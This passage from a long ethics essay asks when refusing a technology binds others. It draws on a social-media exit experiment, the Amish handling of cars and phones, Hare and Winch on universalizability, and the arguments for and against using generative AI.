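The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53. The student stays on TikTok, at a cost of $24, to avoid a loss of $79. When Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok (*Product market traps in social media*).

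People who had never joined, or had already left, were also willing to pay for a joint exit, and including them raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. A student who avoids TikTok can lose out because her classmates use it, unlike a vegetarian, whose dinner is no worse when her neighbour eats meat.

The middle row of the table is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to start a mass departure. After the researchers told students that they expected about 90 per cent of participants to comply, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave, only $16 less than before. Some people like the videos. Some may also want to keep in touch with friends elsewhere, since students estimated that fellow college students made up only 60 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram.

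The experiment's results call for caution. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to close their accounts, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The TikTok answers are also hard to reconcile. About 60 per cent of users would pay for a joint exit, but only a third said they would prefer a world without TikTok, perhaps because they wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end to the platform.

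Students may also have doubted that the campus-wide closure would happen. But those in the Instagram experiment put the chance at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely favoured it more strongly. A parallel experiment on map apps found no trap, which suggests that the students were not simply expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

The loss of $79 is also only what students expect. They may exaggerate how much they would miss, and Simpson cites studies in which people who left or cut down became happier. If students are overestimating the loss, some of them could leave on their own and be glad they did.

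### The objection that leaving is a privilege

Critics of #DeleteFacebook soon objected that only fortunate people could leave Facebook without serious loss. Simpson quotes several of them. The writer Jillian York pointed to people with chronic illnesses, marginalised identities or families spread across the world, who might lose "a potentially vital safety net of support". April Glaser, a journalist, thought users should demand a better Facebook instead of leaving it. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights organisation Color of Change, compared those who left to parents who take their children out of bad schools while other children have to stay.

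Simpson accepts much of this. He agrees that disadvantaged people tend to lose more by leaving social media, because it helps people who lack well-placed contacts or the time to keep up with friends in other ways. He also agrees that telling them to leave is a little insulting, because it implies that they lack moral fibre. And he accepts that people with unearned advantages should sometimes acknowledge the unfairness and try to make up for it.

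But Simpson rejects the comparison with schools. Parents who move to a richer district take resources with them, and they want their child to get a better education than other children, which not everyone can have, whereas everyone could leave Facebook. He prefers a comparison with well-off drivers who buy cars with new safety features. They do it for themselves, but they expand the market and so help to make such cars affordable for other people.

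Jaron Lanier, who wrote a book of arguments for deleting social media accounts, argues instead that privilege makes it harder to justify staying. He thinks people who could easily leave and don't are "failing to use your privilege to defeat a system" that traps the less fortunate. They can best withstand the hardship of breaking the convention, and breaking it makes leaving easier for the next person.

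The payments that non-users offered are evidence for Lanier's view, because they suggest that a popular student who stays on TikTok adds to the pressure on classmates who would rather not be there. But other people want to stay. If a woman with a chronic illness depends on a Facebook support group, each member who leaves makes the group less useful to her. Bursztyn and colleagues identify the same problem with a tax on social media, which would benefit non-users but could harm people who keep using it.

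Lanier's argument therefore works best for people whose friends mostly want to leave too. Others could set up a mailing list, or move the support group somewhere else, before they close their accounts. York complained that people who recommend leaving offer no viable alternative, and providing one would answer her complaint better than staying.

### Sharing responsibility without sharing it equally

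In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) gives a more general account of who should do what about harms of this kind, using the example of clothes made in sweatshops. People usually assign responsibility by finding those who caused a harm and blaming them, which usually clears everybody else. Young calls this the liability model. Under her "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust process is responsible for helping to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can meet this responsibility only by acting with others, because a single shopper who refuses to buy sweatshop clothes will not change conditions in the factories.

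Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, gives four considerations that increase a person's share of responsibility. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* lists them as power over the process, privilege gained from it, interest in changing it, and the ability to work with others.

Applied to Facebook, these considerations would give different people very different responsibilities. An engineer who designs notifications has power that no user has. The secretary of a football club has little power over Facebook but is well placed to organise others, since she can move the club's announcements to another service and take 200 families with her. The woman in the support group has neither power nor privilege, but she has a strong interest in what Facebook does with her medical conversations, and she could campaign for better privacy rules without leaving. Young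 thought that victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, partly because they know most about it, though they often need support from people in safer positions.

Like Lanier, Young holds that privilege increases responsibility. But a well-off man who deletes his Facebook account and tells nobody has not done what Young asks. He may have slightly weakened the convention of using Facebook, which a shopper who gives up sweatshop clothes cannot do, but he has not tried to organise anyone.

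The review essay criticises Young for never explaining exactly what counts as contributing to an injustice. It also defends the liability model, arguing that if two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable, and blaming one does not clear the other. The essay adds that campaigners who blamed Nike for sweatshops made ordinary customers more willing to act. Anger at a company had the same effect in 2018. Young also leaves open how much anyone must do, and admits that nobody can work on every injustice they have a part in.

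### Promises that wait for other people

Many people may be willing to leave Facebook if others do too, but they need a way to find each other. Parents face the same problem when a child says that everyone else in the class has a smartphone. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th asks parents to promise that their child will not have a smartphone until the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade at the same school have signed.

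The threshold changes what each parent risks. Suppose a mother would gladly wait to buy her son a phone if nine other families did the same, but does not want him to be the only child without one. If she refuses on her own, he may be. If she signs, her promise binds her only if nine other families sign too, so he would have company. She can sign without knowing what the others will do, and then find out from the number of signatures.

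Björnsson's three parents on the beach had a similar problem, because what each of them had to do depended on who else was willing to help. The pledge gives parents a new obligation to each other, though it does not settle what they owe their children. Once it takes effect, a father who buys his daughter a phone anyway lets down nine families who relied on him.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Ten families are a large part of a grade with 30 children but a small part of one with 300, where the ten children may not know each other. A higher threshold would protect each child better, but fewer schools would reach it. Nobody enforces the promise, and families who never sign can still make life awkward for those who do.

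Bursztyn and colleagues also recommend voluntary arrangements for students, such as agreed hours without social media. Some of them founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers to organise shared breaks from social media. This gives them a commercial interest in the idea, as James Cropper had in East India sugar, though they say it is an open question whether many people will take it up.

### When an objection justifies a rule for everyone

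Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when a law against social media accounts for children under 16 took effect. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent these accounts or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law does not punish children or parents. In effect, it makes a whole age group abstain together, without anyone having to sign a pledge.

In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than the number of Australians aged 8 to 15, which means that many children had several accounts or that some of the accounts did not belong to children. The count shows that companies acted on the law in its first weeks, but not how many children stopped using social media, because a child can open a new account with a false age or borrow a sibling's.

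When a ban is meant to free children from a trap, how many get round it matters especially. A 14-year-old who obeys while her friends stay on the platform is in the position that the college students would have needed to be paid $55 to accept. She may be worse off than before the ban, when she could at least see what her friends were saying. If most of them have left too, she may hardly miss the platform. Evidence about friendship groups would therefore be more useful than a national total of children who get round the ban.

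A trap can justify a law even if nobody has a duty to leave on their own. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off if everyone worked nine hours a day instead of ten for the same pay. Each could still gain by working the tenth hour while the others went home, so an informal agreement might fail. Mill thought such workers might need a law to carry out their own wishes. Parents who want to delay their children's use of social media are in much the same position when the children's friends go to several schools. Mill also exempted children from his harm principle.

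A ban that binds adults is harder to justify. In the experiment, about 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users would pay nothing for a joint exit. The researchers had also promised to pay students the amount they required if their accounts were closed. A ban would close the same accounts without paying anyone, so the students' willingness to get rid of TikTok on those terms does not show that they would impose a ban on classmates who love it.

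Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad bans make sense for adults. They put more weight on rules against features that make life harder for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them. Regulators could also require fewer notifications by default and let people opt in to more. Such rules would make leaving easier without forcing anyone to leave.

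They are also easier to defend on Mill's principle. Missing a joke that one's friends shared on Instagram is a real loss, but the friends have probably done no harm that could justify stopping them. Mill held that someone who loses a fair competition has no right to be protected from the disappointment. A company that hides a conversation to make outsiders join has less claim to be left alone than the friends having it.

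An objection to what Facebook did in Myanmar would need a different kind of rule. If a platform helps spread hatred that gets people killed, the case for stopping it does not depend on whether its users feel trapped.

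## The Amish: abstention that makes no demand on outsiders

The Amish are a Christian group who trace their churches to an Anabaptist reformer of the 1690s. They give up cars, televisions and home telephones as a group, much as Australia now makes its under-16s give up social media. But the only adults the Amish require to abstain are those who have promised to. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200, in 3,285 church districts of 20 to 40 households. Each district makes its own rules, so nearly every general statement about the Amish has exceptions.

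### How a district decides

Members call their district's rules the *Ordnung*, German for "order". The rules are usually unwritten and cover clothing and leisure as well as machines. Amish people choose baptism as young adults. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, they promise at baptism to obey the rules, knowing that the church may discipline or excommunicate them if they break the promise.

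Amish church members review their rules twice a year, before communion. Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, reports that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, although the bishop manages the agenda and can slow a change down or ignore one that is creeping in. Nolt thinks members really make their decisions informally, as they talk, watch neighbouring districts and try things out.

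Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired magazine, describes a typical trial in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. A man who wants a new device asks his bishop, who lets him try it if he is ready to give it up if it turns out to hurt people. His neighbours then watch what happens. Credit cards failed such a trial because some farmers ran up debts and their families had to help them out. In Kelly's account the bishops decide, whereas Nolt says they can't decide for the church. Practice may differ from place to place.

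The Amish judge a technology by how it will affect their community, not by whether it is wicked. According to *Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007), they want each technology to strengthen values such as humility, equality and simplicity. They also like technologies that keep them visibly different from their neighbours. One minister, whom Peaceful Societies quotes from Wetmore's article, said they ask how an invention "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church".

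### Using and owning

Most Amish people do not own cars. A car lets its owner show off and lets each member of the family go somewhere different, whereas buggies look much alike and all travel at about 10 or 12 miles an hour. A bishop told Nolt that when the horse gets tired, you have to stop. Most Amish people will still ride in a car that somebody else owns, and Kelly saw vans full of Amish men on their way to factory jobs. Nolt explains that a passenger gives up control of the car and has to depend on someone else. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* adds that riding with a neighbour strengthens ties through the time spent together.

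Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) acknowledges that outsiders often ask whether it is hypocritical for the Amish to hire drivers while refusing to own cars. The Amish worry about what happens to a family that can drive off at any moment, and a van that comes at six to take the men to work has much less of that effect. Hiring a driver would be hypocritical if they objected to exhaust fumes or road deaths, since a hired van burns as much petrol as any other. An abolitionist would likewise have remained complicit in slavery if she had paid a neighbour to buy her sugar.

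Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after quarrels over gossip spread on the lines. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Some Amish shops still advertise half an hour in the early morning as the best time to call, because the owner is beside the phone then.

Mobile phones were harder to keep out of the house. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no landlines yet, and many districts might have accepted them if phones had not gained cameras and internet access. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone told a group of young people that the problem was more fundamental than pornography. He thought that nobody makes consistently good choices alone, and that a private screen hides a person's choices from everyone who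 could help.

The "black-box phone" answers that worry. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes it as a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network, with power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, it cannot send texts, and the whole building crew shares it and can hear the call. Nolt, Ems and Elizabethtown College describe similar compromises over other technologies:

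| Technology | What many districts refuse | What many of them accept |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Owning one | Hiring a driver |
| Telephone | A phone in the house | A shared phone outside |
| Electricity | Power from public lines | Batteries, solar panels |
| Computer | A personal computer with internet access | In some districts, a word processor for business |

Allen Hoover, a Mennonite who also drives a horse and buggy, has supplied text-only business computers to churches like these for 21 years. "It has not made me a popular person," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026).

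Amish church members do not always obey their churches' rules on technology. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against those rules, including a minister with a Facebook account. She regards this as room to adapt, which members work out in conversation with family and church, though a stricter observer would call it breaking a promise.

Some districts now allow generative AI, at least at work. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Erik German visited a church in Holmes County, Ohio, that bans smartphones but allows flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access. Lewis Wengerd, who works for a concrete contractor there, researched an excavator by calling ChatGPT's number from his flip phone. In Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, his brother John says that he "can't lay in bed for half an hour" asking the chatbot things. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*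 reports a local historian's estimate that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI, which would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

### Hare: the same rule for anyone in the same position

Is it consistent for an Amish farmer to believe he must not own a car, but have no objection to his Methodist neighbor owning one?

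The philosopher R. M. Hare gave universalizability its best-known modern form in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He argued that someone who says "I ought to do this", and means it morally, is committed to a principle that applies to anyone in a relevantly similar situation. In his example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors may have debtors jailed. If B says that he ought to have A jailed, he must either accept that C ought to have *him* jailed or take back what he said about A.

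Hare's principles can be as detailed as we like. "Nobody should own a car" is universal, and so is "Nobody should own a car after promising their church not to". Hare rules out only principles that mention particular people, such as "Nobody should own a car except me". The farmer relies on the principle about promises. His neighbour has made no such promise, so the farmer can accept Hare's requirement in full and still have no complaint about the two cars. The same goes for an Amish man whose district forbids the e-bikes his cousin rides in Ohio.

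Some of the church's reasons for its rule seem to apply to the Methodist as well. An Amish publication quoted by Nolt says that the use of the car is "hardly wrong in itself", but that it has led the members of American families to live essentially separate lives. If so, the neighbour's family would gain something by giving up driving, but much less than an Amish family does, because a suburban household that sells its cars still won't have a dozen relatives within walking distance. Like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, the household needs other people to give up driving too.

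The Amish also depend on outsiders who use the technologies they avoid. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, among the strictest, will not speak into a telephone, but they ask Johnson-Weiner and other neighbours to make calls for them. They could hardly do this if they thought telephoning was wrong for everybody.

### Winch: two people, one situation, different answers

Some refusals do not come from a promise. In 1957 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the example of a pacifist who thinks he ought not to fight but does not condemn responsible people who fight. Hare would say that the pacifist must either find a relevant difference between himself and the soldiers or admit that he thinks they are acting wrongly.

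Peter Winch disagreed in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), using Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy is a sailor on a British warship in a year of mutinies. Claggart, the officer in charge of discipline, falsely accuses him of plotting a mutiny. Billy has a stammer, and when he is too angry to speak he strikes Claggart, who dies. Captain Vere believes Billy is innocent before God but concludes that he must apply the law, under which the penalty is death, and Billy is hanged.

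Winch thought the case through and found that condemning Billy would have been morally impossible for him, which he distinguished from losing his nerve. Yet he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. On his view, deciding such a question teaches a person something about himself as well as about the situation, so he and Vere could both be right about what each must do, even though only Vere found that he must condemn Billy. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, which defends this argument, says that many philosophers who believe in moral facts would insist that at least one of the two had made a mistake, probably by misperceiving the situation.

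As The Montreal Review notes, Winch exempted only a certain class of first-person judgments. He did not think that a decision is right just because it is sincere.

Critics have tried to explain the case without the exemption. Konstantin Kolenda replied in 1975 that if Vere's decision was a moral one, Vere must have thought it correct "for him or for any other captain". Alweiss's *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) argues that people face dilemmas like Vere's only when moral theory fails to give them an answer, so the story does not show that morality has a force independent of theory. She also sees Vere's conflict as between a moral duty and a political one. Lynette Reid disputes this in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019), which builds on Winch's work.

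Hare's defenders can also count a person's character among the relevant circumstances. The principle would then be that anyone who is incapable of condemning an innocent man ought not to condemn one. Winch would call this idle, because Vere had to decide before he could know whether he was such a person. Winch seems right about how people decide, but a principle can be true even if nobody can use it in advance.

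Billy's position is more awkward for Winch. It is odd to tell a condemned man that hanging him is right because Vere is his captain, but would have been wrong if Winch had been captain instead. Winch's view is easier to accept when there are very weighty considerations on each side, as on Vere's ship, or when the decision mostly concerns the life of the person making it.

### Who is bound depends on the objection

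If someone refuses a technology because it harms third parties, her objection normally applies to everyone in the same position. Suppose a gardener refuses to spray a pesticide because it poisons the wells of nearby villagers. The villagers have the same claim not to be poisoned whoever does the spraying, so other gardeners like her have the same reason to refuse. If a farmer who would lose his crop without the pesticide is an exception, that is because of what he would lose, not because he feels differently about poisoned wells. Similarly, if someone said "I must not eat sugar that people were enslaved to grow, but you may", we would wonder whether she meant the first half.

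Winch's argument could still exempt people who have grave reasons on both sides, but it does little to excuse a man who drives his SUV for fun on a Sunday. If the drive is wrong because it harms flood victims, he cannot defend it by saying that he examined himself and found he could do it.

Someone who abstains out of loyalty to a community, by contrast, need not think that others should abstain too. Kelly met an 18-year-old called David who worked in his father's buggy shop. David saw nothing wrong with cars and knew exactly which one he would buy if the church allowed it, a black Ford with a V8 engine. When he was deciding whether to join the church, he said, he thought about his future children growing up without restrictions, and "I could not imagine it." Another young man might think just as hard and find that he could not stay. Hare can explain why David must keep his promise to the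 church once he has made it. Winch's account better fits the decision whether to join, since neither young man needs to think the other has made a mistake.

A vocation can bind one person in the same way. In 2018 the writer L. M. Sacasas likened leaving Facebook to entering a monastery. Medieval society could not have functioned if everyone had taken vows, but those who did prayed for the rest, kept learning alive and showed that another way of living was possible. Some people, he argued, may similarly be called to leave social media, a sacrifice that others need not make but that benefits everybody. Sacasas had already deleted his blog's Facebook page because it seemed inconsistent with his work as a critic of technology, and he later deleted his personal profile too.

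The comparison with monks answers the complaint that leaving is a privilege, because a monk does not accuse the blacksmith of lacking moral fibre. But it is inexact, because a society of monks would die out, whereas everyone could leave Facebook. It also fits only some reasons for leaving. If people must leave because Facebook spreads hatred that gets others killed, those who can easily do so have no more right to stay than Sacasas had, whether or not they feel called to leave.

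Harm to the user is the most personal reason to abstain from a technology. An Amish man called Henry told Kelly, "If I had a TV, I'd watch it." That is a good reason for Henry not to have a TV, but it doesn't apply to someone who would forget to turn it on. Some products, such as cigarettes, are bad for nearly everyone who uses them, so nearly all their users have a similar reason to stop. Many people think that adults may still take such risks with their own health and time, though Campbell, who wants everyone to leave social media, would disagree.

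Most people who object to a technology have several reasons. A mother may keep her family off Instagram because it makes her miserable, because her church discourages it and because she thinks it endangers other people's daughters. Only the last reason gives her grounds to object when other families use it.

### Judging, telling and compelling

Even that complaint leaves open whether she may only keep quiet, or may also tell her neighbours that they are acting wrongly, or even try to make them stop.

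A person can judge an act wrong and still excuse whoever does it. In *What was your view of Christians as an Amish person?*, a former Old Order Mennonite, whose church held beliefs close to those of the Amish, told MAP Ministry that outsiders had seemed to be in a very dangerous place spiritually, although God might not judge them for what nobody had taught them. MAP Ministry evangelises the Amish, so the people it hears from may not be typical. But the answer shows that outsiders who hear no criticism cannot infer that nobody is judging them.

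According to Amish America's *What do Amish think about other religions?*, the Amish do not evangelise and tend not to criticise other faiths. Nobody is worse off if an Amish bishop also says nothing about a Methodist's driving. But the gardener's silence about the poisoned wells could leave her colleague worse off, because he cannot act on laboratory reports he has never heard of. She may still choose when to tell him, or decide that he would take it better from somebody else.

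Making people stop using a technology needs a further justification, and those who do it do not always think the users have done wrong. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had decided to replace mobile phones with cordless ones that work over a wireless network. Members who had mobile phones gave them up, including any who had used them only to call customers. The church could ask this of them because they had promised to accept its decisions. The Methodist has made no such promise. Under Mill's harm principle, an objection based on loyalty, or on harm to the user, does not justify forcing an adult outsider to comply. An employee who asks her manager to excuse her from using a tool forces nobody else to give it up, though a campaign to drive away a company's customers may come closer to coercion.

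Amish children live without television before they have taken any vow, but parents everywhere decide what comes into the house. Old Order districts also forbid high school, however, so young people deciding whether to take the vow have usually left school after eighth grade. Those who take it and later break it may face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. At least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church. The vow explains why an Amish adult must give up the car when a non-Amish neighbour need not, but the harder the vow was to refuse, the weaker that explanation is.

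## Refusing generative AI, in private and at work

Most people who refuse to use generative AI (software that writes text or code, or makes pictures, on request) do so because they object to harms that fall on others, not because of a vow, so their reasons, if good, apply to their friends and colleagues too. Their nickname is "AI vegans", and an article from Georgia Tech notes that they share vegans' worries about the environment and their own health.

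Nobody knows how many people refuse generative AI on moral grounds. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 never used a chatbot. Of these, 83 per cent said they were not interested, 79 per cent were concerned about their personal information and 76 per cent did not trust the answers. The survey did not offer a moral objection as a possible reason. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of 2,055 adults deliberately limit their use, most often because of privacy and security worries. In Gallup figures for Generation Z that Weinberg reproduces, 19 per cent never use AI and 31 per cent are angry about it, so at least 12 per cent use it despite being angry about it.

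The computer scientist William Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, finds most of the moral arguments for refusal weak, although he detests the AI industry. He starts from a strict rule that a person who can choose a harmless act must not choose a harmful one, however small the foreseeable harm and however great the benefit.

### Work taken without consent

Companies train generative models on enormous numbers of books, pictures and programs, mostly without asking the people who made them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. By Joseph Woods's reasoning about slave-grown sugar, anyone who knows this and uses the models is a receiver of stolen goods.

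Bowman replies that training may be legal, because American law allows some copying as "fair use". He adds that breaking copyright is not wrong if it harms nobody, and he sees nothing good in a monopoly that lasts for 70 years after an author's death. He also claims that downloading copyrighted material does not infringe copyright. This is a mistake, because a download makes a copy, but he is right to ask who is worse off as a result of the copying.

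An illustrator may have grounds for complaint if her customers now ask a generative AI model for pictures in her style. Her complaint, which doesn't depend on copyright law, is that nobody asked whether she would help train a cheap replacement for herself, and she would have said no.

A rule against buying from any company that takes what isn't its own would exclude many businesses besides AI companies, including shops that underpay their staff. Critics of the sugar boycott made the same point about silver forks. Refusers therefore probably don't follow their principle fully, but that doesn't mean AI companies should be exempt from it. A person can refuse to buy from some wrongdoers without refusing them all, and the illustrator has an obvious reason to start with the company that took her work.

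### Electricity and water

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht asks whether a university should forbid its students to use generative AI. He reports that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. He equates this with a year's supply for 2,000 American households, though at an average of about 10,500 kilowatt-hours each it would be nearer 4,800. Either number is a tiny fraction of the country's 145 million homes. He adds that companies have already trained these models for everybody, so whether one university's students use them makes practically no difference to the climate.

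The second step overlooks future production. The chicken at the butcher's is already dead, but the butcher orders more chickens because he expects to sell them, and companies likewise train new models because they expect people to use them.

A better reason not to worry much is that ordinary use takes so little electricity. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours. On a power grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produces about a tenth of a gram. The Sunday driver's 36 kilograms equals the emissions from some 375,000 prompts, or 50 a day for about 20 years. Google's figure leaves out training, however, and an AI agent that works on a program for hours uses far more electricity than a single prompt.

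The energy used by individual prompts also adds up. A billion people sending 50 prompts a day would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 90 times as much as GPT-4's training. Anyone who thinks the Sunday drive is wrong because of its expected harm must also think a pointless prompt is a little wrong. Bowman should find this harder to dismiss than most people, since his own rule forbids even small harms. He answers that the electricity may come from renewable sources, and that the link to any harm is too uncertain to create an obligation. He also asks whether the models would become ethical if they became more efficient, and as far as this objection goes, they would.

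Water use is a more local problem. De Fine Licht accepts that students might affect it by using generative AI, and that a data centre in Sweden does less damage than one in a dry region. He doubts that a ban would save any water, because students might go on using the tools in secret.

He also cites an estimate that AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person doing an equivalent piece of writing or illustration. But a student who lets a chatbot write her essay still eats and heats her room. Her own emissions continue, so the estimate alone isn't a reason to use AI as much as possible.

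### Jobs, and the people who clean up the data

Bowman has several replies to the charge that AI takes people's jobs. One person's use of AI probably puts nobody out of work. Losing a job is harmful mainly because of how the economy treats people without one. Chief executives may be blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, and employers, not AI models, make the decision to dismiss people.

The first reply is true of a programmer who asks a chatbot to explain an error message, but not of a café owner who used to pay an illustrator $200 for a poster and now generates one. He knows whose income he has cut, and by how much. He may still be entitled to do it, as he would be if he learned to draw and made the poster himself, but he can't appeal to the inefficacy objection.

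Other workers suffer while companies build the models. According to de Fine Licht, people in Kenya and Nigeria have had to read offensive and traumatic material to refine AI systems, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. He argues that this work would go on whether or not any one university used the results, but that universities acting together might be able to change it, because AI companies want them as customers and depend on hiring their graduates. This is a better argument for advocacy than for abstention, since a university that abstains silently doesn't use that influence.

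### Weakened thinking

Georgia Tech cites a Microsoft Research study in which people who were more confident in using generative AI showed less critical thinking. This association doesn't show which came first, since people who are less inclined to check things may also trust chatbots more. Bowman's original argument didn't cover AI's possible effects on thinking. After readers raised them, he added that there was scientific evidence of stunted learning in education and that he found the objection compelling.

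*Why I don't use generative AI*, a March 2026 post by an academic programmer, is more tentative. The programmer has not seen AI damage experienced colleagues' thinking, but has seen them change their minds about it very quickly, and expects to be easily caught up in the hype. This resembles the Amish man's reason for not owning a television, and it applies only to people with the same weakness.

The programmer's other reason is about reading code. Someone who reads a colleague's program tries to work out what the colleague was thinking, and the programmer sometimes retypes short pieces of other people's code by hand to follow them. With generated code, the programmer writes, there is nobody to understand. More accurate models steadily weaken the complaint that AI produces "slop", or careless work, but they would not remove this objection. It gives other people a reason to stop using generative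 AI only if they read code for the same purpose.

### Catastrophic risk

Some people refuse because they fear that companies will build AI systems that nobody can control, with disastrous results, and they don't want to pay for it. Suppose that a woman spends $240 a year on a chatbot. Suppose also that the industry will spend a trillion dollars on the way to a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that every dollar adds equally to the danger. Her expected contribution each year is:

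240/1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.02 deaths

That is about a fiftieth of a death, as much as 50 years of Sunday drives by Cullity's figures. But all the inputs are guesses, and the assumption about dollars is especially doubtful. Investors might replace most of the money she withheld. If she pays a careful company that would otherwise lose ground to a reckless one, her subscription could reduce the danger. The doubts about multiplying tiny fractions by enormous harms apply more strongly here than they did to driving.

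The calculation does show that someone who takes the risk seriously can't call her subscription trivial just because it is small. It also suggests that the people who build the systems bear far more responsibility than she does. Matuschak's *Ethics of AI-based invention* makes only one "ought" claim, which is that technologists ought to treat AI as a serious moral problem, because the possible effects are enormous, the uncertainty can't be removed, and their incentives make it easy to reason badly.

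### What use tells companies and friends

Bowman originally accepted only the objection about power. He argues that the AI industry is taking power from workers, and that any act that strengthens the industry is wrong. At first, he denied that ordinary use strengthens it. He wrote that the industry depends on investment and debt and loses money on most subscriptions, so it would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it.

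This can't be right, because investors put in money when they expect customers. Bowman later conceded part of the point, saying that figures on how many people use a product may help to attract investment. *Why I don't use generative AI*, by a programmer, had already drawn on his essay and gone further. It argued that companies put AI into search engines and code editors and then count how often people use it, so every use is treated as evidence that people want the product, even when the user wishes it would go away.

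Friends and colleagues also notice when someone uses AI. The programmer began to wonder about using it after hearing so many colleagues describe how they used it, and does not want to influence others in the same way. Telling people that a model wrote a piece of code seems to recommend the model, but hiding this deceives the people who read the code.

As in Nefsky's example of Beyoncé, influence matters only if there is something wrong with what the followers do. The programmer thinks there is, because a colleague may start paying $200 a month to a harmful company. Even a scrupulous user cannot ensure that the people who copy her will be scrupulous.

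One person's refusal may have little influence on others. *I Will No Doubt Get Lots Of Productive Work Done* is by someone who was teetotal for 27 years with virtually no effect on how much the world drinks. The technologist Anil Dash, whom Willison (2025) quotes, agrees with nearly all the common criticisms of AI but thinks that competing to express them scathingly has done nothing to slow its adoption. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) replies that one raindrop won't wear away a mountain either. It draws on Rieder's *Catastrophe Ethics* for the idea that nobody has to do everything, but that this is no excuse for choosing to do nothing. It advises readers to refuse AI and tell others to do the same, without expecting most people to stop.

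Bowman's own practice is less consistent than his rule. He lectures on what the models can and can't do, presses his university to restrict them, and has set up countermeasures against companies that collect training data. He has spent $10 on AI in total, but he uses commercial models that he can get free through his job, partly to understand them and partly because each use costs the companies a little money.

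### Doctorow, tante and the typo-catcher

In February 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow said in *Six years of Pluralistic* that he checks each day's blog post with a language model before publishing it. He runs the model on his own laptop with a free program called Ollama and instructs it to "find typos". It finds three or four a day, including slips such as "of top of everything else", where every word is spelled correctly. About half of the errors it reports are false positives.

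He expected some readers to object, and called their attitude "purity culture". He argued that a rule against using technology with immoral origins would also rule out computers, because William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist. He also said that collecting web pages to analyse them isn't unethical, since search engines do it. But search engines send people to illustrators' websites, which people may have less reason to visit if they can use an image generator.

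The German technology critic tante replied in a post called *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. As Doctorow reports it, tante objected to the "structural properties" of language models, including how they make learning harder and products worse, and their emissions, water use and electronic waste. In *William Gibson vs Margaret Thatcher*, Doctorow answered that correcting his own punctuation on his own computer does none of these things. He concluded that tante must really be objecting to where the technology came from. In his view, a particular use should be judged by whether it harms or helps anyone.

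Yet the phrases he quotes from tante describe what language models do now, not who invented them. Buying a computer can't encourage Shockley, who is dead, but the companies that trained models on other people's work are still in business. So the two writers seem to disagree about whether it is acceptable to make harmless use of a technology that does harm overall.

Doctorow's use of a language model for proofreading is about as harmless as any could be. He pays no AI company for it, his text stays on his laptop, and the electricity is negligible. In this respect he is like the person who took a discarded dress from the dumpster behind Big Box. Julia Driver would not count that person as taking part in the wrong. But Doctorow also wrote a blog post telling a large audience that a language model had improved his working life. If his practice does any harm, it is probably through that post rather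 than the proofreading.

*An open letter to Cory Doctorow* questions why anyone would need a language model for this job. Hong (2026), in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, wants people to stop treating the dispute as an ethical one, and argues for reclaiming language models instead of rejecting them.

### Using AI and fighting the companies

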